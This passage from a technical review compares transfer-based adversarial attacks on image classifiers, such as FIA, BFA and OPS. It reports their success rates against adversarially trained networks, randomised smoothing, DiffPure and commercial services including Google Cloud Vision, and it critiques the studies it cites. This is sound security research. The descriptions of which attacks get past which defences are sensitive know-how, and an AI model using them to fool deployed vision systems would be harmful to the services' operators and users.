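P2FA and BFA were almost level in the original benchmark, but here BFA leads P2FA by 21 points and slightly outperforms MEF at the larger budget. The code was the same, so the different networks and images must account for most of the change. OPS ranks first in both tests.

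At a budget of 4, BFA fools about one picture in 14. This is more than twice the plain attack's rate, so BFA's objective helps, but the high scores in most papers depend on the larger budget. Attacks on ResNet-50 itself still succeeded more than 94% of the time at this budget, so the smaller budget mainly weakened transfer.

### Adversarial training and purification

A defended network often misclassifies many unaltered pictures, so attack success rates need to be compared with its error rate on unaltered pictures. In the 2026 benchmark, the plain iterated attack "succeeds" on 39.7% of pictures against an adversarially trained network, FIA on 41.1% and BFA on 44.6%. The similarity of these rates suggests that the network would misclassify most of the pictures counted as successes even without an attack.

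In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of unaltered pictures and 25.1% after FIA, an increase of about 3 percentage points. A second network's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. A third network's rate rose from 23.0% to 68.2% under FIA, and even a plain iterated attack raised it to 61.2%. Adversarial training can therefore block nearly all of a feature attack's effect, but does not always do so.

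Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. It resists feature attacks well in the 2026 benchmark, where FIA succeeds 28.0% of the time and BFA 33.0%, compared with 27.4% for momentum. But OPS succeeds 69.4% of the time and DRA 85.7%, so smoothing does not stop transfer attacks in general.

The purifier DiffPure cleans a picture by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. In the 2026 benchmark, FIA gets past DiffPure on 12.1% of pictures, no better than momentum, while BFA does so on 26.0% and OPS on 88.9%.

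In Zhao and colleagues' tests against DiffPure, FIA and NAA do better than the momentum attack, succeeding on 28.5% and 29.2% of images compared with 21.4%. The error rate on clean images is 8.3%. A plain attack using an adversarially trained surrogate succeeds far more often, at 69.4%, as does CDA, at 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute these higher rates to perturbations that look like meaningful image content, which a purifier is less likely to remove.

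Older purifiers offer less protection. In the 2026 benchmark, BFA succeeds on 78.0% of pictures against HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, although the momentum attack succeeds on only 17.9%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FIA fooled PubDef, a defence designed to resist transfer attacks, on 92.6% of pictures. A plain iterated attack fooled it on 48.7%, and it misclassified 4.6% without any attack.

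### Targeted attacks

Feature attacks do much worse when they have to make the target model predict a particular wrong class. Suppressing the features of a beagle makes "beagle" less likely, but does not determine which class the model predicts instead.

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen class, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages are again calculated from the individual results.

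| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven other networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 24.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Logit attack | 57.2 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 47.6 | 11.1 |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 18.5 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.7 | 47.9 |

BFA's success rate falls from about 81% in the untargeted test to below 4% in the targeted one. The attack transfers poorly, and its objective is also badly suited to the task, since it fails on three quarters of the pictures even on the surrogate itself.

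The results of Wang, Ge and colleagues do not support their conclusion that changing intermediate features works consistently better than changing the final logits. The logit attack, which only raises the score of the chosen class, transfers better than feature-space fine-tuning, which strengthens that class's features in a middle layer. Clean Feature Mixup does far better than both, but it mixes features from other pictures into the surrogate's layers during the attack, which makes it closer to a random distortion than to an attack on selected features.

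The other strong methods also vary the surrogate's input. The Everywhere Attack works on many small regions of the image, to cover every area that a network might attend to. L2T learns which image transformations to combine at each step. It was not designed for targeted attacks, but it beats the Everywhere Attack by 24 points on the other networks.

Defences stop nearly all of these attacks. Except for those of OPS, almost all the successes in the last column are against HGD. OPS oddly reaches the chosen class on 45.2% of pictures against the adversarially trained network but only 13.0% against an undefended vision transformer. No other attack in the table exceeds 0.2% against that adversarially trained network, so the OPS result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

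### Commercial vision services

A real-world attacker may know nothing about the target's architecture, training pictures or list of classes. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation on image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The study applied each of 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack to 200 pictures, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification.

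Success was difficult to measure because these services return several labels with a confidence for each, and their labels do not match those of ImageNet. Amazon's service, for instance, labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" with more confidence than "baseball", which is not really a mistake. Mao and colleagues therefore had to adapt the usual measures.

In the 2022 study of commercial services, transfer attacks performed poorly on average but still succeeded at a rate clearly above zero. One-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, as expected if iterated attacks overfit the surrogate. In the 2018 laboratory study of 18 networks, examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 had transferred best for every attack, but no architecture was consistently the best surrogate against the commercial services. The 2022 study covered only older attacks, none of which target features.

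Zhao and colleagues later included feature attacks in a test on Google Cloud Vision, a deployed system whose training and architecture they did not know. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, FIA and NAA kept their lead over momentum, succeeding on 74% and 73% of pictures compared with 61%. A plain iterated attack succeeded on 55%, and the generator GAPF on 94%.

The size of that lead is uncertain. All the success rates for this service are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 pictures. With a sample that small, a rate of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. The high rate for the plain attack is surprising, since the same attack fooled an ordinary vision transformer on only 21.2% of pictures. Google's service uses a different set of labels, which may make an answer easier to count as wrong, so the comparison between attacks is more informative than the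 rates.
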